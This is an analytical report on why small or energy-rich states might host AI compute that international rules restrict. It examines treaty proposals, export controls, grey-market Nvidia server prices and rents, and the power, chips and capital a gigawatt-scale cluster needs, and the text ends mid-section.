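# Economic incentives for small and energy-rich states to host unregulated AI compute

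## What an AI compute haven is and which rules it would help developers avoid

An AI compute haven is a state that hosts the hardware on which developers build and run AI systems but declines to apply or enforce rules that other states have agreed on. The term follows "tax haven" and reflects a similar worry. If a group of countries limits what developers may do with large numbers of AI chips, a country with spare electricity, capital or land could sell space and power to developers those limits shut out. Compute here means the processing capacity of AI chips, whether the developer owns the chips or rents them by the hour. An excluded buyer is a developer that the rules bar from buying or renting the compute it wants in markets that follow them. The premium is what that buyer pays above the price in those markets.

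AI governance researchers tend to mention compute havens as a caveat. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments regulate AI developers through the companies that rent them chips. They conceded that the scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with looser oversight.

A state could become a haven by refusing to join the agreement, by joining without enforcing it, or by lacking the capacity to enforce it. A refusing host can advertise openly and sign long contracts, but other governments know whom to penalize. A non-enforcing host signs and passes the required law but does not check whether data centers comply. It keeps a member's trading rights for as long as the other members believe it is enforcing the rules. This probably makes its offer more valuable to customers but also easier to lose,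 since one exposed tenant could end the arrangement. A host without capacity may intend to comply but employ nobody who can tell what ten thousand chips are doing. Such a state becomes a haven unintentionally, and most of the gain would presumably go to the data-center operator and its tenant.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, build the same distinction into a scheme for certifying countries. Assessors would check whether a state has written the agreed standards into law and whether it can reliably enforce them. The scheme is modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body on money laundering, which rates countries on 11 practical outcomes. A state that chooses not to enforce its law and one that can't look much the same from outside, since both have the law in place and an unlicensed cluster running. Penalties can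 persuade an unwilling government to enforce the law, but one that lacks the capacity needs inspectors, so Trager and colleagues suggest that the certifying body supply monitoring as a service to states that want it.

### Why the rules attach to chips

An advanced AI model needs algorithms, data and compute. Trager and colleagues think compute may be the easiest of the three to control internationally, because anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but a chip that one developer is using isn't available to others.

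The concentration of the chip supply chain also helps. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make them. China has its own supply chain, which Scher and colleagues describe as emerging. Large numbers of installed chips are hard to hide because they need big buildings and enormous amounts of power. They judge that a site with more than 100,000 Nvidia H100-class chips is easy to find and that intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

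The weakness of rules on compute is that a developer doesn't have to be in the same country as the chips it uses. It can send its code and data over the internet to a data center abroad and download the finished model. Inspectors can enter the data center only with the host state's permission, so rules on compute are effective there only if the host cooperates.

### Chips, rentals, colocation and licenses

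An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple multiplications and additions at once. Engineers count these as floating-point operations, or FLOP. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion per second at 16-bit precision. US export controls use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length. One H100 therefore has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. Regulators can add the TPP of individual chips to get a single figure for a whole data center.

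Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, by passing huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting the parameters after each step. At large scale, it takes thousands of chips that exchange results continuously. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, doesn't change the parameters. It needs much less compute and bandwidth between chips than training does, though a company that serves millions of users still needs a great many chips in total. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy to another country in an afternoon, so a developer avoiding a limit on training needs the haven during the training run but perhaps not afterward.

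Some developers buy chips and put up their own buildings. Others use colocation, where a landlord rents out a building with power and cooling and the tenant brings its own chips, or cloud rental, where the provider owns the chips and customers pay for hours of use. A cloud provider necessarily knows a good deal about its customers. According to Heim and colleagues, billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to tell a large training run from inference and to add up the compute it used, but they don't show what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a safety test. A colocation landlord knows only how much electricity the tenant uses and what is in the lease. A host state could therefore attract excluded buyers simply by not requiring providers to keep such records or hand them over.

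An export license is a government's permission to ship a controlled item abroad. Its main weakness is that the government grants it before the item is used. Egan and Heim (2023) write in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that an exporting government can't recall chips or control their end use after shipment, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time. A government that wants to influence what happens after shipment has to get the host to agree to conditions beforehand, as the United States did with the Gulf states.

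### What an agreement might restrict, and its terms for outsiders

Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave national regulators to oversee firms. Aviation works roughly this way. A UN agency audits each country's oversight of its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. Under one version of the standards, certified states would require licenses for AI firms that train at scale, for each model trained with more than a set amount of compute (10^24 FLOP is the example given), and for data centers with more than roughly 1,000 high-end chips. Licensed data centers would have to report customers who train the most capable models and could not provide compute to unlicensed firms or projects, so an unlicensed developer could not use any large data center in a certified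 state.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, describes a plan under which states would lose valuable trade if their rules were too lax or they failed to enforce them. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and would ban exports of AI chips to those countries. The stricter version makes these bans a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with a haven could lose its own certification.

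The import ban would reduce what an excluded buyer is willing to pay for compute in a haven. A model trained there could not lawfully be sold in certified markets, so the remaining buyers would be those who don't need customers in those markets, such as a developer with a protected home market. It is uncertain how well the ban would work, since Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products.

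The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is far more restrictive. The institute is a US nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. The agreement would start with a coalition led by the United States and China, whose members would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a level that 50 to 100 models had passed by mid-2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors in the facility. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to be at a declared site open to inspection.

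The number 16 is based on how long training would take. At 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster is too slow to be worth much. By simple scaling, which ignores the losses that come with larger clusters, 1,000 H100s would reach the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. The chips would cost around $31 million at the same unit price. The size of a useful haven therefore depends heavily on where the rule sets its threshold. Under this draft, a developer could break the training limit in a building small enough that Scher and colleagues are unsure anyone could find it, but keeping up with the largest AI companies would take a site too large to hide.

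Non-members would face a presumption of denial for AI chips and the equipment to make them. They could still rent chips inside member states, where inspectors would monitor their use, although members could close this route too. Leaving it open would take away much of a haven's ordinary business, because a hospital or bank in a non-member country could legally rent what it needs. The haven's remaining customers would mostly be those who want compute for forbidden uses.

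A refusing host's stock of chips would also shrink, since AI chips typically last only a few years. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about threefold a year, so an old stock of chips could train better models each year. They want the agreement to restrict AI research partly for this reason.

The draft calls its final measures protective actions. If sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council did not stop a project aimed at superintelligence, or if there was no time to try them, a member could sabotage the data center, seize the chips or destroy them by military force, even on non-member territory. If a small state believes this threat, no plausible rent would compensate it for such an attack.

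### What is in force

As of December 2026, no treaty that limits the training of AI models appears to be in force. OhmyNews' *미국과 중국의 위험한 AI 질주... 빅테크들은 속도조절*, a South Korean report on the situation in September 2026, describes the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights as the most advanced of the current efforts. The European Union ratified the convention in May. The United States signed it in 2024 but has not ratified it, China is not among the states that may join, and the text has no provision for monitoring AI research and development. Talks on the narrower subject of autonomous weapons have not produced binding rules either. In November, governments agreed only to extend those talks for two more years, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

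The coalition that Scher and colleagues have in mind looks unlikely. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to a hotline for AI incidents, and that Trump told reporters he would "rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot". The demand for binding controls comes from elsewhere. That month, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed a call for mandatory testing and for a UN body able to verify compliance. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* lists the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and Singapore among the signatories. Signing a declaration is easy, but it is at least weak evidence that some small and energy-rich states don't see an advantage in staying outside the rules.

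### Export controls as a stand-in

Because there is no treaty to study, the best available evidence comes from US export controls on AI chips, in place since October 2022. These controls legally bind exporters, restrict the same hardware a treaty would, and have excluded some buyers, whom third countries must decide whether to serve. Scher and colleagues cite them as an especially relevant precedent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes converting them into a "Secure Chips Agreement". Its members would refuse large quantities of the best chips to any state not found compliant with international safeguards, and could lift the restriction once the state complied.

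The comparison with export controls has two serious limits. First, the controls serve the interests of a single state. Egan and Heim describe their purpose as limiting China's ability to obtain and develop chips for advanced AI. Other governments never agreed to that aim, and a country that hosts Chinese customers risks trouble with the United States but may gain favor with China. Under a treaty that included both powers, a haven could not count on either for support, so the record of export controls probably understates the pressure it would face. Second, a treaty among the September signatories alone would not include the United States and would have much less control over the chips, so in that case the record would overstate the pressure.

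The other limit is that export controls mostly exclude buyers by nationality, while a treaty would restrict an activity. The controls apply to a Chinese company that wants controlled chips for a customer-service chatbot, but not to an American company training the largest model in the world. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an advocacy essay, reports that the Trump administration recently used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, whatever they meant to do with them. The controls also had a gap that neither treaty proposal would leave inside member states. In 2023, as Egan and Heim observed, Chinese companies could lawfully rent through the cloud the same chips they could not buy. That was three years before the November 2026 US rule on Malaysia's data centers and their Chinese customers.

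So the prices and quantities in the export-control record include a lot of ordinary commercial demand that a treaty would not restrict, and in that respect they overstate the market for a haven. They also leave out the richest potential customers, the leading American developers, which would become excluded buyers under a cap on training. But those companies keep their staff, bank accounts and most of their customers in countries that would presumably be members of the treaty, and a contract with a haven would put all of that at risk.

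## What buyers shut out of the regular market pay for computing power

US controls bar Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, and reporters have followed these companies' spending more closely than that of other excluded buyers. Journalists track what they pay through the price of a server that holds eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. In late 2025 this server cost about 4 million yuan in China. By the end of April 2026 it cost about 7 million yuan, or roughly $1 million, compared with about $550,000 in the United States (Pan, Mo and Chen, *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China*, Reuters, 2026).

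The price passed 8 million yuan by summer, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Servers built on the A100, a chip from 2020, also rose, from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000. Six-year-old chips normally lose value, so this increase suggests that buyers were taking whatever they could get. Three Chinese resellers told the South China Morning Post that the B300 server cost about 22 million yuan in early December, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026).

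| Date | Price in China | Price in the US | China ÷ US | Who gave the Chinese price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4m yuan ($0.59m) | $0.5m | 1.2 | Anonymous industry sources |
| April 2026 | 7m yuan ($1.02m) | $0.55m | 1.9 | Anonymous industry sources |
| Summer 2026 | over 8m yuan ($1.17m) | $0.4m–0.55m | 2.1–2.9 | Chip traders |
| December 2026 | 22m yuan ($3m–3.3m) | $0.77m–1.2m | 2.5–4.3 | Three resellers |

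The ratios are calculated. The first three rows use April's exchange rate of 6.83 yuan to the dollar. The last row has a range because the press rounded 22 million yuan to $3 million, but it comes to $3.3 million at the exchange rate used in other November reports.

These figures are good evidence of a steep rise but weaker evidence of its size. Reuters spoke to four anonymous people in the industry, and only two of them gave the US price. The Financial Times interviewed several Chinese chip traders, according to Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. Traders benefit from quoting high prices, and buyers may not pay what they ask. Some Chinese listings reached $3.4 million, but these were unverified and many of the sellers could be middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. The US price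 is not much more certain, since the same article puts it at $550,000, which would make the December ratio more than five.

Most of the latest price rise came before the US rule of 16 November 2026, which restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. The price had already reached $2.8 million a week before that, according to Downing (2026) in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

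### The shortage of 2026

Some of the rise had nothing to do with exclusion, because compute became scarce for everyone in 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the rent on an H100 under a one-year contract rose from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most observers had expected the old chip to get cheaper. Demand for coding agents and openly available models had jumped. Memory prices rose several-fold, and server makers raised their prices by even more than their costs had risen, which led some operators to put off building clusters. By March, spare capacity was almost impossible to find on any terms, and customers had already booked everything due to come online before August or September.

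The price of renting a B300 also rose outside China. An index kept by Liquid Compute, a New York startup, put it at $4.55 per chip-hour in November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026, a rise of 70 percent, according to *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* in The Business Times.

The shortage means that excluded buyers must offer more to make hosting them worthwhile for a would-be haven. A data center that can fill its space with lawful tenants at $7.72 has no reason to take an excluded one unless that tenant pays enough above that price to cover the trouble it may cause. The incentive therefore depends on the premium over the lawful price, which was itself rising for most of the year.

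### Do renters pay the same premium?

A haven would mostly rent out compute, so rents are more relevant to it than the price of a server in Shenzhen. According to Pan and colleagues, the rent on a B300 server in China had risen as high as 190,000 yuan (about $27,800) a month in April on a one-year contract. With eight chips per server and 730 hours in an average month, that is $4.76 per chip-hour.

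The nearest US figure for that month is the B200's spot price of $4.95, which the venture capitalist Tunguz takes from an index by the data company Ornn. So a Chinese company that would have paid almost double to buy the server seems to have paid nothing extra to rent it.

The two prices are not directly comparable. The B200 is a slightly older chip with less memory, so a B300 ought to cost more. The $4.95 is also a spot price, which is what someone pays to start today with no commitment, and it had more than doubled from $2.31 in six weeks. Tunguz estimates that contract prices follow spot prices with a delay of about 90 days, so an American who signed a one-year contract in April probably paid less than $4.95. A broader index of market quotes, described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, put the B200 at $3.68 in April. The Chinese rent was 29 percent higher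 than that, but it was based on 190,000 yuan, the top of the Chinese range. These figures suggest that renters in China paid a premium of between zero and 30 percent, while buyers paid a premium of about 86 percent.

Rents in China didn't double when the purchase price did because owners who had bought servers early had lower costs and had to compete with one another for tenants. At 190,000 yuan a month, a server bought for 4 million yuan in late 2025 earns back its price in 21 months, before electricity and other running costs. One bought for 7 million takes 37 months. An American owner who paid $550,000 and charged between $3.68 and $4.95 would need 19 to 26 months. Early Chinese buyers could therefore charge roughly US rents and make roughly a US return.

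In April, Chinese companies could also still lawfully rent the same chips in Malaysia or Japan, so landlords in China couldn't charge much more than data centers in those countries did. The price of a server also reflects how many years buyers expect chips to stay scarce, while a one-year rent reflects only the first year. Finally, part of any rent covers power, buildings and staff, and the export controls don't affect those costs.

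Rents did catch up to some extent. By summer, rates inside China matched or exceeded US ones, according to a Financial Times survey reported by Tom's Hardware. After the November rule removed much of the foreign alternative, B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10 percent within weeks, though the only source is one reseller quoted by Freedom Bunker. By the same article's calculation, $3 million, the price of one server in China, would pay for about six years of round-the-clock rental at US rates. In April, the Chinese purchase price would have covered about three years at the US spot rate. Six years is probably longer than the chips stay useful, so a company that can rent abroad wouldn't buy at that price.

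### A disputed contract in China

The highest reported rent is about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg put at roughly 350 percent above the going US rate. According to financing documents that Bloomberg obtained, the Chinese AI developer Moonshot signed in August to rent 32 Nvidia B300 servers for 432 million yuan, about $65 million (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the servers' owner.

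The 350 percent figure is hard to use as a rental premium. A price 350 percent higher is 4.5 times as high, so the implied US rate is about $450,000 per server, which is what a server cost to buy in the United States for much of 2026. The contract may well show a large premium, but only if it is short, because the hourly rent depends on how long it runs. Spread over one year, $65 million for 256 chips comes to $28.90 per chip-hour, almost four times the October index. Over three years it is $9.63, or 25 percent above the index, and over five years it is $5.78, which is below the index.

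### When excluded buyers paid less

In 2024, renting banned AI chips cost less in China than in the United States. Four small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, which draws on the Financial Times. The United States had banned sales of the A100 to China almost two years earlier, but so many chips were still reaching the country that the ban did not make them scarce.

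Larger and more careful companies did not offer this discount. Alibaba and ByteDance charged rates similar to Amazon's, between $15 and $32 an hour, according to TechRadar's *Report claims renting slower Nvidia AI GPUs is cheaper in China*. TechRadar suggests the two companies were avoiding chips of doubtful origin.

Excluded buyers went from getting a 40 percent discount in 2024 to facing a purchase price several times the US level in 2026, so there is no standard premium for being excluded. The premium depends on how well governments enforce the exclusion. Under a treaty, if many states hosted excluded buyers, compute would be plentiful and no host would earn much extra. The premium would become large only when nearly all other suppliers had stopped, and by then the remaining host would be easy to single out.

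### What a Chinese customer paid in Japan

Prices inside China include the cost and danger of getting hardware there. A host state outside China instead sells access to chips it imported lawfully. The best-documented contract of this kind belongs to Datasection, a Japanese company that moved from marketing software into data centers. The Russian technology site ServerNews relayed the Financial Times' account in December 2025. Datasection signed the $406 million contract in July 2025 with a client it describes only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. The newspaper's sources say the client is Tencent. Datasection agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200 chips, which it installed near Osaka. The parties say they comply with all applicable laws.

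The hourly price again depends on the length of the contract. Tencent reportedly reserved most of the first 15,000 chips for three years, but the account also mentions a five-year term, with an option for two more, in connection with a second data center in Sydney. Tencent, if it is the client, pays $3.09 per chip-hour if the Osaka contract runs for three years, or $1.85 if it runs for five. These prices are about a third above and a fifth below the US spot price of the B200 in early March 2026, which was $2.31 just before it rose sharply.

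Three years seems the more likely term for Osaka, given where the five-year figure appears. Even with a three-year term, the premium is modest, and the comparison is loose because the parties signed eight months before the March price. Datasection had little leverage to ask for more, since other foreign operators could lawfully serve the same client. But it didn't depend on this client either, and told the newspaper that if it lost the client, it might have to stop for "say, a week" before finding others.

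Price changes in November 2026 give a rough check on this. When the new rule drove Chinese customers away, operators in Asia tried to resell their capacity to Americans. The Liquid Compute index for the B300 fell by 7 percent, to $7.19. Rents on some multiyear contracts reportedly fell by 30 to 40 percent, mostly in Southeast Asia, although Freedom Bunker also quotes a Goldman Sachs note that other rental indices had not moved. If an operator had to cut its rent by 7 percent to replace a Chinese tenant, that tenant had been paying a premium of about 8 percent over what the next customer would pay. A 40 percent cut implies a premium of 67 percent. The upper figure probably overstates the premium, because so much capacity came onto the market at once and SpaceX was cutting its own rents in the United States at the same time.

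### Paying with deposits

A customer can also take on costs and risks that the operator would normally carry. This appears to have happened at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data-center capacity in Southeast Asia. Reuters reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth a total of $13.3 billion, for Nvidia hardware whose sale to China the United States restricts. Some of the largest entries involve Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. They include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and an order of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. According to Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals*, both entries amended an existing agreement for computing services, so Apex was paying to use the chips, not buying them.

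The deposit and the order each come to $3.45 million per system. A server with eight chips cost about $500,000 in the United States at the end of 2025, so these systems must be much larger. Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72. If the entries refer to those racks, Apex's deposit was about $47,900 per chip. That is around 90 percent of what Datasection paid, which was $54,400 per chip for its B200s and $52,100 for a later order of B300s.

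Deposits are normal in this business, but not deposits this large. Until recently, according to SemiAnalysis, prepayments above 20 percent were unusual for contracts of four years or more. Datasection's contract was worth about 1.5 times the cost of its hardware. At that ratio, a deposit of 90 percent of the hardware cost would be about 60 percent of the contract's value.

Other evidence also suggests that the customer financed the chips. In June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged computer and network equipment to Apex as security for its obligations, according to corporate records described in The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. Lenders usually ask for that kind of security, though a customer with a large deposit at stake might do so too. Culper Research, a short-seller, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba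 had financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, so its allegation is weak evidence on its own. But Reuters separately found, according to Business Today, that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other compute suppliers roughly $4.2 billion up front.

The records don't identify who used the computing capacity or establish that Chinese companies accessed it remotely. Megaspeed says it complies with the law, and Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

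If Apex did finance the hardware, it paid a premium that wouldn't appear in the hourly rent. If Megaspeed paid no interest on the deposit and would otherwise have borrowed at 10 percent, the deposit saved it $4,790 per chip each year, or 55 cents for every hour of the year. Apex also risked not getting its money back, and that risk became serious when the US government blacklisted both companies in November 2026. The arrangement is attractive for a small state because a local operator could fill a data center with chips without having the billions to buy them.

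### How high a premium could go

All these prices come from particular markets at particular moments. To judge what an excluded buyer might pay under a treaty, it helps to ask when it would walk away. The most it will pay above the ordinary price is

*ceiling on the premium = V − A − R*

where *V* is the value of the forbidden work after paying for compute at the ordinary price, *A* is the value the buyer could get from its next-best alternative, and *R* is the expected loss from being cut off before the work is done. The alternative might be weaker chips, a smaller model that the rules permit, or waiting.

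Suppose a developer wants 10,000 B300s for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours, which would cost $173 million at $7.19 an hour. The finished model would be worth $600 million, the best lawful alternative would leave the developer with $250 million after costs, and there is a 20 percent chance of losing everything because the host gives in to pressure. Then *V* is $427 million, *R* is $120 million, and the ceiling on the premium is $57 million, or $2.39 per chip-hour, which is 33 percent of the ordinary price. If the risk of being cut off rises to 30 percent, the ceiling falls slightly below zero and the developer would not buy. If the risk stays at 20 percent but there is no useful alternative, the ceiling is $307 million, and the developer could pay almost three times the ordinary price. The inputs are invented, but the result is very sensitive to the alternative and to the buyer's trust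 in the host.

The Chinese record fits this reasonably well. Rents stayed near US levels while lawful rental abroad was a close substitute, which made *A* high. The largest companies still have other options. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card in October, at a total list price of over $35 billion, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. Each card cost under $12,000, compared with about $375,000 for a single B300 at the December price in China. The same money would have bought fewer than 100,000 B300s, if that many had been for sale.

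*R* appears in the contracts. Datasection may cancel if the United States changes its rules on China, so the client carries that risk. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot dropped a deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, worth $150 million, in the week the US government announced the November rule. A buyer that has seen this will want a lower price or a short contract from the next host.

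### Why a barred developer might pay more or less

A developer whom a treaty bars from a large training run differs from a Chinese cloud company in ways that affect all three terms and would raise the ceiling. It could be much richer, and it might believe that the model would put it ahead of every competitor. It would also need the compute for only a few months. It might therefore be able to tolerate a one-time premium that would ruin a cloud company, which has to earn back its rent every month by serving customers. Chinese companies could lawfully rent compute in Japan and Malaysia, but this developer would have no lawful alternative if the treaty's members enforced the limit well.

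On the other hand, the cloud company knows what its work is worth because customers already pay for it, while the value of an untrained model is a guess. A ban on importing products made with the model would reduce that value further. The barred developer may also have a decent alternative, which is to train a model just under the limit and improve it with better algorithms. It probably faces a higher risk of being cut off, too, because it needs thousands of chips working together in one place, which is hard to hide. The cloud company can spread its work over several small data centers, so losing one would do little damage. Developers save copies of a model during training, so an interrupted run could resume elsewhere, but only if another host has enough free chips.

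Grey-market prices are a poor guide to what a very large data center could charge, because they come from much smaller orders. The disputed Moonshot contract covered 256 chips. At the December price in China, 100,000 B300s would cost about $37.5 billion, against $10 billion to $15 billion at US list prices. Few buyers could afford the difference, and an order of that size would push up the price or go unfilled. A few desperate buyers can sustain a price of $3 million for a handful of servers, but a host that wants to fill a very large data center has to set a rent that its largest tenant will pay for every chip in the building.

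## What a gigawatt-scale training cluster needs

The largest AI developers now want data centers that use a gigawatt or more of power. Quartz (2026) counted five sites of at least 1 GW due to open that year. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear plant. Such a site needs steady electricity, a grid connection or its own power station, chips, capital, cooling, fiber, skilled staff and protection from attack. A rich host can buy some of these immediately, but others take years or need another government's permission.

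### Electricity and the connection

A constant 1 GW load uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year. It is often unclear from announcements whether a stated capacity covers the whole site or only the IT equipment (the servers and the switches that connect them). *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that a whole facility typically needs 1.3 times as much power as its IT equipment, mostly because of cooling and electrical losses. A host that promises 1 GW for IT equipment therefore needs about 1.3 GW of supply.

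The price of this electricity has only a modest effect on a cluster's annual cost. 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, relays estimates that the research firm Bernstein published in June 2026. At a fairly high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 1 GW site pays about $1.3 billion a year for power, while its buildings and equipment lose about $7.9 billion in value. Free electricity would cut this combined cost by only 14 percent.

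Delay is more expensive than electricity. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claims that a 1 GW site can earn about $40 billion a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. He sells the equipment, so he has an interest in a high figure. But even at half his figure, a month's delay would forgo more revenue than the site spends on electricity in a year. So an energy-rich state probably attracts tenants mainly with spare power they can use soon, and much less with low power prices.

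Having enough power stations doesn't guarantee a timely grid connection. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid in the United States take over 55 months to process. Companies shorten the wait by generating power on site, and xAI and Meta have each generated hundreds of megawatts this way. Reaching a gigawatt requires major infrastructure, such as a large gas pipeline, and developers generally treat off-grid power as a stopgap. On-site generation can therefore replace a grid connection only where the host has fuel nearby. On a small national grid, suddenly switching a single load of this size on or off could also endanger everyone else's supply.

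One advantage of training is that it can pause. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the US grid could take 76 GW of new data centers if they agreed to reduce their use for 22 hours a year. At Bernstein's rate of depreciation, 22 idle hours would waste about $20 million, which is trivial for a site like this. But a site that ran only on solar power for eight hours a day would waste more than $5 billion a year, so it would need batteries or backup power.

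### Chips

Scaling up from three published projects, a gigawatt would power roughly 300,000 to 430,000 chips, depending on the model. The United States approved 35,000 Blackwell chips each for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, enough in each case for a 100 MW data center, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Humain has since announced 14 MW of B300s (about 6,000 chips) and 70 MW of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin (about 21,000 chips), The National reported.

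| Project | Chips per GW | Price per chip, with its share of the server | Hardware per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 Blackwell, 100 MW | 350,000 | $54,400 | $19bn |
| 6,000 B300, 14 MW | 429,000 | $68,750 | $29bn |
| 21,000 Vera Rubin, 70 MW | 300,000 | $126,400 | $38bn |

The chip counts per gigawatt and the totals are calculated. The first price is what Datasection paid for its B200s in Japan, the second is the US price of a B300 server in April 2026 divided by eight, and the third comes from Bernstein's estimate of $9.1 million for a 72-chip rack. B300 servers cost more by December, so the total in the middle row would now be at least $41 billion.

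Bernstein counts only 3,557 Vera Rubin racks per gigawatt, or about 256,000 chips. Most of the difference probably comes from what each gigawatt figure includes. Bernstein's racks draw 3.1 kilowatts per chip, or 3.9 with the rest of the site. Humain's announcement implies 3.3 kilowatts per chip, so its 70 MW probably covers only the IT equipment. A gigawatt can run fewer Vera Rubin chips than B300s, but it provides considerably more computing power with Vera Rubin because each chip is much faster.

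For a state that needs an export license, chips are the hardest input to secure with money alone. Even the wealthy Gulf states had to wait until November 2025 for 35,000 chips each. Just Security reports that G42 had earlier sought 100,000 a year. Smuggling is unrealistic at this scale because 429,000 B300s would cost $161 billion at December's grey-market price in China.

### Capital

Bernstein estimates a cost of $47.3 billion per gigawatt, with $32.3 billion for the racks and about $15 billion for land, buildings, and electrical and mechanical equipment. *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports the same total from the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, but Foxconn may be repeating Bernstein's figure. Huang put the cost at $50 billion in October. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer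 to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which is the measure Bernstein uses. More expensive memory and a newer chip explain part of the difference between Epoch AI's estimate and Bernstein's. But Bernstein's figure for the previous chip generation was already $40.5 billion, so the two also count costs differently.

A figure for the power plant is harder to find. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on Bernstein's research into the previous chip generation, attributes about 6 percent of spending to generators and turbines, or around $2 billion per gigawatt based on the article's other proportions. Some of this is presumably backup equipment, so a host with no spare generation would probably pay more. Even if a full power plant cost three times as much, it would add only about 12 percent to Bernstein's total.

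Few small states could raise $47 billion, but they may not have to, because a tenant can bring its own chips or finance the operator's chips with a deposit, as Apex may have done for Megaspeed. The host may then need to raise only the $15 billion for the site, or nothing if a foreign developer builds it.

Each percentage point of interest on $47 billion costs $470 million a year. If a host country's risks add three points to the rate, the extra interest exceeds what free electricity would save. Asianet Newsable reported that yields on bonds issued by CoreWeave, a large American provider of AI compute, approached 15 percent in October 2026. A new operator in an untested country would presumably pay more.

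### Cooling and water

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, and evaporating water is an efficient way to remove it. Removing 1 GW of heat by evaporation alone takes about 0.4 tonnes of water per second, or 35,000 cubic meters a day. Data centers can use much less water by also cooling with outside air or with chillers, which work like large air conditioners.

A dry country can therefore cool the site with more electricity and equipment instead of water, or desalinate seawater. At an assumed $2 per cubic meter, the full 35,000 cubic meters a day would cost $26 million a year, or 2 percent of Bernstein's figure for the power bill. Heat and drought raise the cost of a site but shouldn't rule it out if the host has spare power for cooling on the hottest days.

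### Fiber, and why training can be far away

Distance slows services that need to answer users quickly. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so a data center 10,000 km away adds at least a tenth of a second to every round trip. That delay is tolerable for a single question, but a program that makes 50 calls to a model, one after another, takes at least five seconds longer.

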